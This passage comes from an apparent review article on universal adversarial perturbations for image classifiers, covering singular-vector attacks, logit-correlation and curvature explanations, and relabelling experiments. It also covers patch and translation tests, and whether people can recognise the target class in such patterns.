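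Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, used singular vectors without referring to labels or decision boundaries at all. They took the outputs of one of the network's hidden layers, $h(x)$, and used the fact that a small pattern changes these outputs by approximately $J(x)\,\delta$. The matrix $J(x)$, called the Jacobian, holds the slope of every output of the layer with respect to every pixel value. They then looked for the pattern that disturbs the layer most over a small batch of photographs:

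$$\max_{\delta} \sum_j \|J(x_j)\,\delta\|_q^q \quad \text{such that} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty = 10 \;\;\text{(pixels 0–255)}.$$

The solution is a generalised singular vector of the stacked Jacobians. The best patterns computed from 64 photographs with $q = 10$ had fooling rates of 60% for VGG-19, 52% for VGG-16 and 44% for ResNet-50 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. Patterns computed from only 16 photographs reached 56% on VGG-19. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) extends the method to patterns that change only a limited number of pixel values.

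The patterns consist of dense, edge-like texture. Several look very similar to other researchers' images of what activates the edge-detecting first layer of GoogLeNet, according to Khrulkov and Oseledets. Attacks based on layers near the input also tended to be stronger than those based on later layers. They tentatively suggest that the pattern makes the network detect many false edges. This would fit the finding that a pattern made for one network can fool others, since most image networks learn to detect edges. The VGG-19 pattern even fooled VGG-16 more often (60%) than VGG-16's own pattern did.

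A pattern can therefore fool a network on more than half of all photographs even though it is constructed without reference to any class. Similar mathematics also applies to data in which a pattern cannot resemble an object. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) computes a shared direction from the gradients of neural networks that recover messages from noisy transmissions.

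### The pattern as evidence for a class

Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured whether the photograph or the pattern has more influence on a network's output. They fed the network an input $a$, an input $b$ and their sum $c = a + b$, and recorded all 1,000 logits each time as vectors $L_a$, $L_b$ and $L_c$. They then calculated the Pearson correlation of $L_c$ with each of the other two, for instance

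$$\mathrm{PCC}(L_a, L_c) = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(L_a, L_c)}{\sigma_{L_a}\,\sigma_{L_c}}.$$

The correlation is 1 if the two vectors rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The input with the higher correlation counts as dominant.

They first checked the measure on ordinary photographs. In their example, the logits for the sum of two photographs had a correlation of 0.88 with those for one photograph and 0.19 with those for the other. The network labeled the sum "wood rabbit", the same label it gave the photograph with the higher correlation. They then repeated this on VGG-19 with 1,000 random pairs. In 445 pairs, the sum received the label of one of the two photographs, and 96% of the time it was the photograph with the higher correlation. The 96% excludes the other 555 pairs, where the sum's label matched neither photograph.

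The researchers then replaced one photograph with noise or a perturbation. Their supplement (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, *Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images*) gives the following results for VGG-19, using a photograph of a lorikeet (a kind of parrot) and the target label "sea lion".

| Added to the photograph | Correlation with the photograph's logits | Correlation with the added input's logits | Network's answer |
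|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.97 | 0.21 | lorikeet |
| Universal, untargeted | 0.14 | 0.84 | Yorkshire terrier |
| Universal, targeted | 0.06 | 0.95 | sea lion |
| Image-specific, untargeted | 0.95 | −0.01 | macaw |
| Image-specific, targeted | 0.62 | 0.25 | sea lion |

With either universal perturbation, the output depends almost entirely on the pattern, not the photograph. Zhang and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations are features and that "images behave like noise to them". Each image-specific perturbation has little influence on its own and changes the label by interacting with the photograph it was made for. We can therefore infer little about the content of universal perturbations from evidence about the content of image-specific ones.

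The size of a perturbation doesn't explain the difference. In another test, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 25 out of 255 levels left a correlation of 0.91 with the photograph. The universal perturbations could change each pixel value by at most 10 levels.

The perturbation results come from only a few photographs, although a space shuttle on ResNet-152 and a water tower on AlexNet gave broadly similar results. The targeted pattern's 0.95 is also partly due to the optimisation, which raises the sea lion logit on every photograph. The untargeted pattern is a fairer test, and its 0.84 is still far above the photograph's 0.14.

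The measure also helps explain why the pattern fails on some photographs. When the researchers added the sea lion pattern to a photograph of a pineapple, the photograph kept its label. The logits of the combined image had a correlation of 0.85 with those of the photograph and 0.28 with those of the pattern. The pineapple photograph also dominated when combined with a photograph of a jeep. Some photographs apparently contain such strong evidence for their own class that the pattern can't outweigh it.

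### What the backgrounds contribute

If photographs act as noise, an attacker might try using actual noise instead. Zhang and colleagues did this for VGG-19, again with "sea lion" as the target, and also tried plain white pictures.

Optimising over Gaussian noise gave a striped pattern without meaningful sea lion features. The network's highest logit for this pattern alone was "zebra". When added to real photographs, it had a fooling rate of 33.5% but a targeted success rate of 0.0%. Optimising over the white backgrounds gave a pattern that looked much like the successful sea lion patterns, and the network's highest logit for it alone was "sea lion". But its targeted success rate on real photographs was 0.1%.

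Unrelated real photographs, by contrast, work nearly as well as ImageNet's own training photographs. Averaged over eight target classes, the targeted success rate on VGG-19 was 68.8% with COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and 71.6% with ImageNet. So the backgrounds need the structure of real photographs, and calling their contribution "noise" is imprecise.

The white-background pattern is a real example of the gap between resemblance and mechanism: neither its look nor the network's label for it alone predicted what it would do to photographs. (The judgement that it looked like the other patterns is the researchers' own, and it concerns one class and one network.)

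### The directions a network needs

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, connected the geometry with classes. They used the curvature method to find strongly curved directions for each class, then moved many pictures along one direction at a time and tracked the class scores. Along a given direction $\hat d$ (a vector of length 1), the curve for a class score had nearly the same shape whatever the starting picture. The score for class $c$ was therefore roughly a sum of two separate parts,

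$$F_c(x) \approx G(x \cdot \hat d) + H(x_\perp),$$

where $x_\perp$ is everything in the picture at right angles to $\hat d$. If $G$ rises steeply enough, adding more of $\hat d$ makes class $c$ win for almost any picture. A universal perturbation is then a large dose of something the network already uses to recognise the class.

To show that the network uses these directions, Jetley and colleagues projected pictures onto only the most curved ones and measured accuracy as they added more. In many cases, relatively few directions recovered most of a network's accuracy, while the flattest directions contributed little. Universal and image-specific perturbations both lay mostly in the same curved directions. Accuracy with these directions was also nearly identical on training and test pictures, so the weakness isn't overfitting in the usual sense.

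Removing the vulnerable directions should therefore reduce accuracy, and a test with image-specific perturbations supports this. Shrinking photographs from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarging them again reduced the fooling rate of precomputed perturbations on AlexNet from 100% to 41.7%, but also reduced accuracy from 57.8% to 48.1%. Making the same perturbations ten times stronger raised the fooling rate to 88.3%.

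Jetley and colleagues' account also explains why untargeted patterns tend to favour a few labels. They say that particular directions belong to particular classes, so a pattern built from such a direction favours its class even when no target was chosen. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had guessed instead that the favoured labels occupy large regions of picture space.

Adding a direction to an image and subtracting it often had similar effects, which would be surprising if the direction depicted an object. Jetley and colleagues suggest that networks learn to ignore the sign of contrast, because a black bird and a white bird against a blue sky are both birds.

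### Do the explanations compete?

Zhang and colleagues present their explanation as an alternative to curvature, noting that their method makes strong patterns without using the shape of the boundary. In their supplement, they report that the 2017 method, which steps towards boundaries, reaches a fooling rate of 28.2% on GoogLeNet when it uses substitute photographs, compared with 76.8% for theirs.

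This shows that an attacker can ignore curvature, but the finished pattern may still lie along curved directions. The 2017 method has no curvature term either, yet its patterns lie along strongly curved directions. In the linear example, the two explanations coincide because the best pattern is both normal to the boundary and the strongest available evidence for the answer B.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make this connection explicit for networks that represent more classes than they have internal dimensions. The directions for different classes then have to overlap, an arrangement called superposition. In their simplest model, a matrix $W_e$ compresses the input, and each class $c$ has a vector $w_c$ that turns the compressed input into a logit. The perturbation that best raises class $k$ over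 class $j$ is

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j).$$

The vector $w_k - w_j$ is the normal to the boundary between the two classes and the difference between their evidence directions. The input $x$ doesn't appear in the formula, so the same perturbation is best for every input. However, Stevinson and colleagues tested image-specific attacks rather than universal perturbations. Those attacks closely matched the formula in small artificial networks (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match).

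Different explanations can fit different patterns. The hidden-layer patterns of Khrulkov and Oseledets need only disturb the network, while a targeted pattern has to make the network predict a chosen class. The same pattern can also push one network toward its target class and only disturb another. When Zhang and colleagues tried their sea lion patterns on networks they weren't made for, the fooling rates outside the closely related VGG pair ranged from 35% to 60%, but the targeted success rate never exceeded 1.7%. Between VGG-16 and VGG-19, the targeted rate was 13.7% in one direction and 44.5% in the other. A pattern that is strong evidence for "sea lion" in one network usually just disturbs another, which gives little reason to expect people to see a sea lion in it.

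The effect of the perturbation in *Semantic Router* depends on what each image shows, so the claim that photographs act as noise also has limits.

### Why a class feature need not be recognisable

Jetley and colleagues give an example of a class feature that looks nothing like its class to people. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, one of their directions for "frog" is a faint diamond-shaped striping, and the network labels a picture of a deer as a frog when the striping is added. The striping is evidence for "frog" in this network, and networks use such directions to classify ordinary pictures correctly.

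Superposition is one reason. The class directions overlap, so the smallest change that raises one class's score often changes the evidence for others. When Stevinson and colleagues perturbed an image to make a classifier label a truck as a car, the perturbation also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". They forced the overlap by narrowing the network's last stage. On CIFAR-10, the overlaps predicted these side effects well when the stage had two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89) but poorly when it had ten, one per class (0.16). A person who could make out anything in such a perturbation would see a mixture of cues for and against several classes.

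Another reason is how many pictures a network assigns to each class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the confidence passed 90%. Then they estimated its number of dimensions from the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along perpendicular axes:

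$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

This measure of dimension equals 1 if the samples vary along a single axis and reaches its maximum if they vary equally along all axes. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the samples scored about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of a class scored about 10. Nearly all the samples looked like noise to a person. CLIP gave a similar result, and its set of samples for a string of random letters had about as many dimensions as its set for "a photo of a bedroom".

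So most of the possible images that an ordinary network confidently labels "cat" look nothing like a cat, and an optimiser that only has to raise the cat score can do so without producing a recognisable one. But universal perturbations aren't random samples from this set, so they needn't look like noise. The researchers who made the sea lion patterns could see sea-lion-like shapes in them.

Robust classifiers narrow the gap somewhat. For the most robust CIFAR-10 networks that Salvatore and colleagues tested, the average estimate fell to about 250 dimensions. One of these networks produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, but only for classes with estimates between 80 and 140. Those estimates are still roughly ten times the figure for real photographs.

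## Testing whether the recognisable part of the pattern is what works

Networks can use evidence for a class that looks nothing like the class, yet researchers often see the target class in targeted universal perturbations. Park and colleagues ran the most direct tests of whether these visible shapes change the network's output. They made universal and image-specific perturbations with the same kind of gradient method, so the two differ mainly in how many photographs one pattern has to work on.

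Most of the tests use the same ResNet-18 as before, with the same ten broad groups of six ImageNet classes each (ImageNet-M10). The budgets ε are also the same, 6 in ℓ2 (pixels 0–1) or 8/255 in ℓ∞. The network classifies 95.7% of unperturbed test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. To make an image-specific perturbation, Park and colleagues take ten gradient steps of size ε/3 towards the target label. All the perturbations are targeted, so the results may not hold for untargeted ones.

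### Scoring patches on their own

The patch test has four steps:

1. Take a universal perturbation for one class and cut out 64 patches of 80 × 80 pixels at random positions. Each covers about 13% of a 224 × 224 picture.
2. For an ℓ2 pattern, multiply every patch so that its norm equals that of the strongest patch. Patches from an ℓ∞ pattern have similar norms already and need no adjustment.
3. Add each patch to the test photographs, with no change anywhere else, and record its success rate.
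4. Look at the patches with the highest and lowest success rates.

Without step 2, a patch could outperform others simply because it holds most of the total change. After step 2, if a patch with a bird's head outperforms a patch of speckle, the reason is how its pixels are arranged. In ℓ2 patterns, the low-scoring patches started out much weaker, so the adjustment favours them.

Under both norms, the patches that looked most like the target class had the highest success rates. The researchers conclude that the most visible parts of the pattern have the most influence on the network. They also varied the strength of several patches of a "bird" pattern by multiplying them by a range of factors, and the more recognisable patches did better at every strength.

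This is good evidence about the mechanism, but the researchers themselves judged what looked like a bird, and they knew the target. They recruited no participants and did not score the patches for recognisability, so the correlation between recognisability and success rate can't be calculated. A stricter test would ask people outside the study to name all 64 patches without seeing the success rates.

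The test also keeps one part of the pattern and discards the rest. To support the claim about mechanism, researchers would also need to remove the recognisable part and see whether the pattern fails. Park and colleagues describe removing only the low-scoring patches of ℓ∞ patterns, either by blanking them or by pasting copies of the best patches over them. Both changes lowered the success rate, so a bird's head works better with its apparently meaningless surroundings than with copies of the head in their place. The researchers call the surroundings' contribution a small boost and suspect that it depends on an interaction with the rest of the pattern.

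They didn't run the patch test on CIFAR-10, because on those small pictures the recognisable part already seems to fill most of the pattern.

In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), Menn, Feng and colleagues split image-specific perturbations along the outline of the photographed object. For each of 200 ImageNet photographs, they averaged 2,700 untargeted perturbations, made with 270 networks and ten noisy copies of the photograph per network. A perturbation from one network looked like noise, but the averages showed recognisable shapes, usually the photographed object with light and dark reversed. Adding such a perturbation therefore weakened the object's contrast.

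Menn and colleagues then kept either the part of the pattern inside the object's outline or the part outside it, and set every value they kept to plus or minus 0.02 on a 0–1 pixel scale, about five of 255 levels. Four test networks averaged 81.8% accuracy on the plain photographs. Depending on the attack, their accuracy fell to 32.2–37.0% with the inside part added and to 60.6–69.0% with the outside part added, even though the inside part was smaller.

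The area inside the outline clearly matters more, but some of the difference may have nothing to do with the pattern's shape. A network presumably recognises a shark mainly from the pixels that show it, so any disturbance there should do more harm. Testing random changes of the same size inside the outline would show how much of the difference this explains. The perturbations tested here also work by hiding what is in the photograph, whereas a targeted universal perturbation has to add signs of something that isn't there.

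### Shifting the pattern

In the translation test, Park and colleagues slid patterns across photographs and measured how quickly the patterns stopped working. They computed a separate perturbation for each of 256 test photographs, shifted it horizontally and vertically by multiples of four pixels, and added it to the same photograph. Any part shifted past one edge reappeared at the opposite edge. They did the same with ten universal perturbations of equal norm, testing each on all 256 photographs.

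Image-specific perturbations for "bird" were no more effective than chance (10%) when shifted by more than eight pixels. Universal perturbations kept part of their effect across shifts of varying sizes. The results were similar without wrap-around, and the researchers report a similar pattern on CIFAR-10.

They explain the difference with a short argument. Let $T$ be a shift and $\delta$ a universal perturbation for label $t$. A shifted photograph $T(x)$ is still an ordinary photograph, so $\delta$ should work on it too:

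$$C(T(x)+\delta) = t.$$

Now shift the whole picture back. If the network gives the same answer wherever things are in the picture, the label stays the same:

$$C\left(T^{-1}(T(x)+\delta)\right) = C\left(x + T^{-1}(\delta)\right) = t.$$

So the shifted pattern $T^{-1}(\delta)$ works on the original photograph. Since $x$ can be any photograph and $T$ any shift, every shifted copy of a universal perturbation should also be universal. The argument's first step fails for an image-specific perturbation, which was not designed to work on $T(x)$.

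Both assumptions are only roughly true. Photographers tend to put the subject near the middle, and networks are somewhat sensitive to position. This may be why the universal patterns lose some strength.

The argument holds whatever the pattern looks like. A fine, repetitive texture could pass the translation test as easily as a bird's head, so the test doesn't show that recognisable shapes are what change the network's output. The test does show that universal perturbations tolerate shifts, as human vision does, and that image-specific ones depend on exact alignment with their photographs. The same argument applies to any change that turns ordinary photographs into other ordinary photographs, such as mirroring. Strongly tilted photographs are rarer, which fits Xu and Singh's finding that rotated copies of a standard universal pattern worked less well.

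Another experiment supports the point about alignment. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, made image-specific perturbations for CIFAR-10 pictures (ℓ∞ budget 16/255), then flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the perturbed pictures. The network still gave the target label 95.1% of the time. Image-specific perturbations can therefore still work when they move with the photograph, but in Park and colleagues' test they failed when shifted relative to it. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different pictures and budgets, but it agrees with the logit correlations, in which image-specific perturbations had little influence of their own.

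### Teaching a new network with perturbations alone

A pattern can control one network without containing anything that would help another network recognise real birds. The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues measures how much useful class information perturbations contain by training a new network only on perturbed pictures, each labelled with the attack's target class. In the basic version, the experimenter picks each target label at random, so the visible contents of a picture don't help the new network predict its label. In a harder version, a fixed rule sets the target label based on the true one, so every cat might be labelled "dog". A network that relies on visible contents then learns to call cats dogs, and fails on normal test pictures.

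Ilyas and colleagues got the following test accuracies. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, labels shifted by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

When Crawford and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments, they got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule. Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on pictures relabelled by the fixed rule. The designs that learned more from these pictures were also fooled more often by the original perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues take this as a sign that perturbations transfer because different networks learn the same non-robust features.

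*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes perturbations that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and that a new network can't learn from. Crawford and colleagues made their version with an attack that pushes one network towards the target label while keeping a group of identically trained networks at the original label. The attacked network gave the target label 98.1% of the time, but networks trained on these perturbations reached only 11.3% accuracy with random labels and 7.8% with the fixed rule, where guessing gives 10%. The perturbations were also fragile, and 85.7% of the pictures went back to their original label after the flips, crops and other changes.

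Researchers also disagree about what the new network learns in the successful cases. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) explains this by geometry alone. In its account, the attack pushes each cat picture a short way across the first network's decision boundary, and the relabelling gives it the label from the other side. A new network trained to separate the moved pictures ends up with nearly the same boundary as the first, so it classifies unaltered cat pictures correctly. In contrast, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) prove in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* that, for wide two-layer networks, the perturbations contain enough class-specific features to learn from.

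*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) accepts that non-robust features help ordinary classifiers but finds that they help much less with other kinds of training, such as learning to fill in missing parts of pictures. The worst result across four kinds of training was 0.307 for the non-robust features of CIFAR-10 and 0.791 for the robust ones.

This dispute matters less for comparing universal and image-specific perturbations, because both go through the same procedure. Even if the test accuracy doesn't measure "real" features, it still shows which kind of perturbation passes on more of what a classifier has learned.

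### The universal version of the experiment

Park and colleagues repeated the random-label experiment with universal perturbations, but had to make three changes. They computed one perturbation for each batch of photographs, because computing one for every photograph would take too long. They kept only the photographs on which the perturbation worked, and cut the image-specific collection to match. They also balanced the collection so that a photograph's original label didn't help predict its new one.

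The researchers trained new ResNet-18 networks for 400 passes with several learning rates and batch sizes, and reported the best test accuracy for each collection. During training, they used random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes.

| Pictures and budget | Trained on image-specific perturbations | Trained on universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-M10, ℓ2 budget 6 (pixels 0–1) | 74.5% | 23.2% |
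| ImageNet-M10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 1 (pixels 0–1) | 64.3% | 23.3% |

Chance is 10% in every row, so the new network learns something from the universal perturbations, but not much. The researchers note that a ResNet-18 can reach more than 30% with its internal features left at their random starting values. Reusing patterns within a batch doesn't explain the gap, since using more distinct patterns raised accuracy only slightly.

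Universal perturbations also transferred less well than image-specific ones. Park and colleagues made both kinds with one ResNet-18 and tried them on a VGG16 and on a second ResNet-18 trained from a different random start. They counted only photographs that the first network had misclassified after the perturbation and whose true label wasn't the target. Image-specific perturbations produced the target label more often for every class on both networks.

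This is consistent with the high transfer rates that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported for universal perturbations, because those were fooling rates, which count any changed answer. Zhang and colleagues' sea lion patterns also changed many answers on other networks, but rarely to "sea lion".

### From one photograph to many

An image-specific perturbation is the case K = 1, where the base set contains one photograph. By increasing K, Park and colleagues could observe the change from image-specific to universal perturbations. They computed ℓ2 perturbations (budget 6, pixel values from 0 to 1) for different values of K and repeated the relabelling experiment with each.

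| Base-set size K | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy of the new network | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

The rise from K = 2 to K = 4 suggests that differences of a few points mean little, but the overall fall is large, and most of it happens by K = 32. The researchers used one fixed training setup for this series, which may be why the last figure is below the 23.2% they got after trying several setups.

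In the patterns for "bird", recognisable shapes become obvious only at about K = 64 and above. Between 16 and 32 photographs, the patterns have already lost most of what a model could learn from them but don't yet look much like birds, so the shapes can't be what removes the class information. More likely, both changes happen because each pattern has to work on many photographs at once, but they start at different values of K. Park and colleagues suggest there may be a trade-off between the two properties but say its exact nature isn't obvious.

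Park and colleagues tested whether the fall happens because the photographs share the budget. If so, each photograph at K = 2 would in effect get an image-specific perturbation of half the size. They therefore made ordinary image-specific perturbations with a budget of 3 instead of 6. Networks trained on these reached 76.6%, compared with 57.1% for K = 2, so sharing the budget can't explain the loss. Optimising for even two photographs together seems to produce a different kind of perturbation. The researchers suggest that the pattern has to interact with different non-robust features in different photographs.

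The variety of the photographs matters less than their number. The new network reached 23.2% with a base set of mixed photographs, 23.9% when all the photographs came from one broad group, such as dogs, and 27.1% when they came from a single ImageNet class, such as one breed of terrier. The researchers also tried a base set made of many altered copies of one photograph. The patterns had similar but fainter shapes, so even this set brought out part of the resemblance.

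### Could leaked robust features explain the result?

A test accuracy of 23.2% is low enough that a flaw in the experiment might explain all of it. Goh (2019) described such a flaw in the original relabelling experiment in *Robust Feature Leakage*. A small perturbation can't reverse a robust feature, but it can shift it slightly, and a new network might learn from that shift.

Ilyas and colleagues illustrate this with a feature $f$ that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker who can change it by up to 0.1. The label $y$ is 1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog". After random relabelling, the average of $y \cdot f$ is zero, so the feature doesn't predict the label. The attack then raises $f$ by 0.1 in every picture labelled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 in every picture labelled "dog", which raises the average to 0.1. A network can learn to use $f$ from that slight correlation, and it would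 be right every time on unaltered pictures, where $f$ is 1 or −1. If instead every cat is relabelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the average is −1 + 0.1 = −0.9, and a network that learns to use $f$ gets unaltered pictures wrong.

Goh measured the leakage with ten simple features from a robust linear classifier. A linear model trained on only these features of Ilyas and colleagues' randomly relabelled CIFAR-10 pictures reached 23.5% accuracy on normal test pictures. (Goh compares this with 88%, but that matches Ilyas and colleagues' result for Restricted ImageNet. Their CIFAR-10 result was 63.3%.) The 23.5% is a lower bound on the leakage, since more complex robust features might leak more. When trained on the pictures relabelled by the fixed rule, the linear model reached only 6.81%, below chance, so leakage can't explain why networks learn from those pictures.

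Park and colleagues ran both kinds of check on universal perturbations, using the ℓ∞ collection, which had a baseline of 26.5%. When they shifted the labels by a fixed rule, so that robust cues pointed away from the new label, the new network still reached 19.1%, whereas leakage would have pushed it below 10%.

For the other check, they took networks already trained on normal photographs, froze their internal features and trained only a final linear layer on the universal collection. They then tested each network on normal photographs.

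| Source of the frozen features | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| The ordinary network used to make the perturbations | 36.9% |
| The same design from a different random start | 35.0% |
| An ordinary VGG16 | 26.4% |
| A robust network | 22.3% |

If the new networks learned from the universal perturbations only through robust features, the robust network's features should have done at least as well as any others. They did worst, which supports the view that non-robust features carry some of the information. But their score of 22.3% is well above chance and only about four points below the VGG16 and the network trained from scratch. The result rules out leakage as the whole explanation but doesn't show that leakage is small. Robust networks may not give a clean test anyway, since Crawford and colleagues argue that robust features contain useful non-robust ones.

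In the last check, Park and colleagues took a universal perturbation for "bird", made with an ordinary network and an ℓ2 budget of 6 (pixel values 0–1), and multiplied it by a range of factors before adding it to photographs. Larger factors raised its success rate on that network and on a second ordinary one. The pattern had no effect on a robust network at any scale, and neither did separate patches of it. If the pattern consisted of faint robust cues, amplifying it should eventually have worked on the robust network. A pattern made for the robust network, with a budget of 30, did affect that network, and it also fooled the ordinary network even when scaled down.

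The researchers conclude that the pattern relies mainly on non-robust features and that such features "may not be entirely unintelligible to humans". A network can be fragile because it relies on a real but very faint bird's head. People can make out the bird once the pattern is strong enough, but the robust network doesn't respond to it. People and the robust network therefore use different cues here, which makes robust features a poor stand-in for what people can see.

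### Other networks and newer models

Park and colleagues found similar shapes with a VGG11 network (K = 512) too, but they don't report patch tests for it. The detailed measurements come almost entirely from ResNet-18 and ten broad classes. Broad classes may favour generic shapes, because a pattern that only has to produce "bird" can use any bird's head. A pattern for a single species of finch would have to be more specific.

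Crawford and colleagues (2026) later repeated the image-specific relabelling experiment with a ResNet-50. Huang and colleagues (2025) studied universal perturbations made from groups of CLIP encoders. They say that targeted patterns generally match what people see, and that untargeted patterns became clearer with more encoders. The average loss of accuracy across eight image datasets rose from 69.2% with 16 encoders to 75.6% with 64.

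Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarity and strength go together. This evidence is weaker than the patch test, because they judged clarity by eye and because adding encoders could improve both without either causing the other. Patterns made with a different set of photographs looked much the same, but patterns made with encoders trained further on aerial and satellite pictures resembled those pictures. The shapes evidently depend more on what the encoders have learned than on the photographs used to make the patterns.

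Averaging over many models seems to affect the pattern in roughly the same way as averaging over many photographs. In both cases, the quirks of a single model or photograph tend to cancel out. Menn and colleagues' averages show that this can produce recognisable shapes even in image-specific perturbations.

### Why a clearer pattern can teach less

A pattern with a visible bird's head can teach a new network less about birds than a pattern that looks like noise. A person who recognises the head already knows what birds look like, so a rough outline is enough to remind them. The new network starts with no knowledge of birds and has to learn everything about them from the perturbations. Similarly, someone who had never seen a bird and learned the word from a thousand copies of one cartoon duck might not apply it to an ostrich.

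Image-specific perturbations give the network a wider variety of cues than universal ones do. Suppose a classifier relies on a hundred faint cues for "bird". An image-specific attack can use whichever cues work best with the content of each photograph, so thousands of these perturbations together may cover most of the hundred. A universal perturbation can use only the few cues that work on nearly every photograph. Computing more universal perturbations adds few new cues, because patterns for the same class look alike whatever their starting point.

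A fixed pattern also gives the new network an easy way to avoid learning about birds. Suppose it learns to detect the "bird" pattern $\delta$ by multiplying each pixel value by the matching value of the pattern and adding up the results. For a perturbed training picture, this gives

$$\delta \cdot (x + \delta) = \delta \cdot x + \|\delta\|_2^2.$$

The second term is the same for every picture that contains the pattern. With an ℓ2 budget of 6 (pixels 0–1), it can be as large as 36, and it predicts the training label regardless of how much the photograph resembles a bird. A normal test picture has only the first term, $\delta \cdot x$, so the detector helps only to the extent that real birds match the pattern.

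Networks do take such shortcuts. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, 2021) studied perturbations that people add to their pictures to stop others from training useful models on them. A simple linear rule can match these perturbations to their labels almost perfectly, and networks learn that rule instead of the pictures' contents. Artificial perturbations built only to be separable by such a rule were just as effective at preventing useful training. Universal perturbations should be at least as easy to separate, because the pattern is nearly the same for every picture that gets a given label.

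Park and colleagues didn't test this explanation. One test would be whether the networks that scored only 23.2% on normal photographs were close to perfect on new photographs carrying the universal patterns. If so, they had learned to recognise the patterns very well, and learning anything else would have done little to improve their performance in training.

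## Comparing what people and models see in the pattern

Almost all judgements so far about what universal perturbations look like come from the researchers who made them, including Park and colleagues' finding that the most effective patches most closely resemble their target. Someone looking for a bird can find one in a fairly vague shape. A naming test instead asks people who don't know the target what they see, and researchers can then compare their answers with the model's.

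### How to run a naming test

A naming test could go like this:

1. Amplify every pattern in the same way and show it alone, without a photograph.
2. Ask participants to type what they see, and let them answer "nothing".
3. Show the pattern again with a list of labels and ask them to pick one.
4. Mix in random noise of equal norm, processed in the same way, as a control.

The typed answers test recognition better than a list of labels, because a list suggests answers to participants. They are harder to score because someone has to decide whether "pigeon" counts as "bird". That person should follow a rule fixed in advance and should not know the target.

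A participant who guesses at random from a list of 20 labels is right 5% of the time on average. But people favour some labels, and if they call 30% of the noise pictures "bird", the baseline for the bird patterns is 30%. Scores also depend on the foils (the wrong labels on the list), because a faint winged outline is enough to choose "bird" over "truck" or "mushroom", but not over "aeroplane".

People also disagree with one another, which limits how well any model can match them. Suppose $n$ people name a pattern and $n_c$ of them choose label $c$. The share of pairs who agree is

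$$A = \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If seven of ten people say "bird" and three say "aeroplane", 24 of the 45 pairs of people agree, or 53%, while a model that answers "bird" matches 70% of the people. The highest agreement a model can reach is the share of people who give the most common answer. For Reznik and colleagues' generated pictures, a participant's choice matched the majority answer of the other participants 85.0–86.8% of the time, more often than it matched the choice of a single other participant.

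Their study is also a good guide to running such an experiment. Participants marked each choice as certain, hesitating or guessing, labelled five unambiguous photographs as an attention check, and saw 30 pictures twice so the researchers could measure consistency. The researchers excluded 4 of 64 people based on these checks, very fast answers and long runs of the same answer.

The closest precedent for a naming test comes from Menn and colleagues, who used image-specific perturbations. They divided 200 averaged perturbations into four sets, and twelve participants per set chose a label for each perturbation from a list of 20. After the researchers dropped the best and worst scorer for each set, participants were right 80.7% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the VGG-16 network. The right answer was the class of the original photograph, not a target class. The result shows that people can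 recognise objects in amplified perturbations, but the test didn't measure whether a pattern designed to make a model answer "bird" looks like a bird.

In studies of universal perturbations, people have answered other questions. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, showed ten volunteers photographs overlaid with targeted universal patterns. They asked the volunteers to name each photograph's category and say whether it looked normal, but not to name the pattern.

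### Guessing the machine's label

The largest set of naming experiments used other kinds of adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight online experiments with 1,800 people. They told participants that a machine had given some pictures surprising labels, and asked them to guess those labels.

Four of the experiments used 48 "fooling" images, which were made from scratch rather than by perturbing photographs. An evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to a picture and keeps those that raise a classifier's confidence in some label. This produced abstract designs that the AlexNet network labelled with high confidence as objects such as "bagel" or "pinwheel". The other experiments used coloured static from a similar algorithm, handwritten digits with altered pixels, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models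 of objects with adversarial textures.

Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants agreed with the machine more often than chance, and for how many pictures agreement was above chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) later used the same data to calculate the average share of pictures on which a participant agreed with the machine. The table gives both measures.

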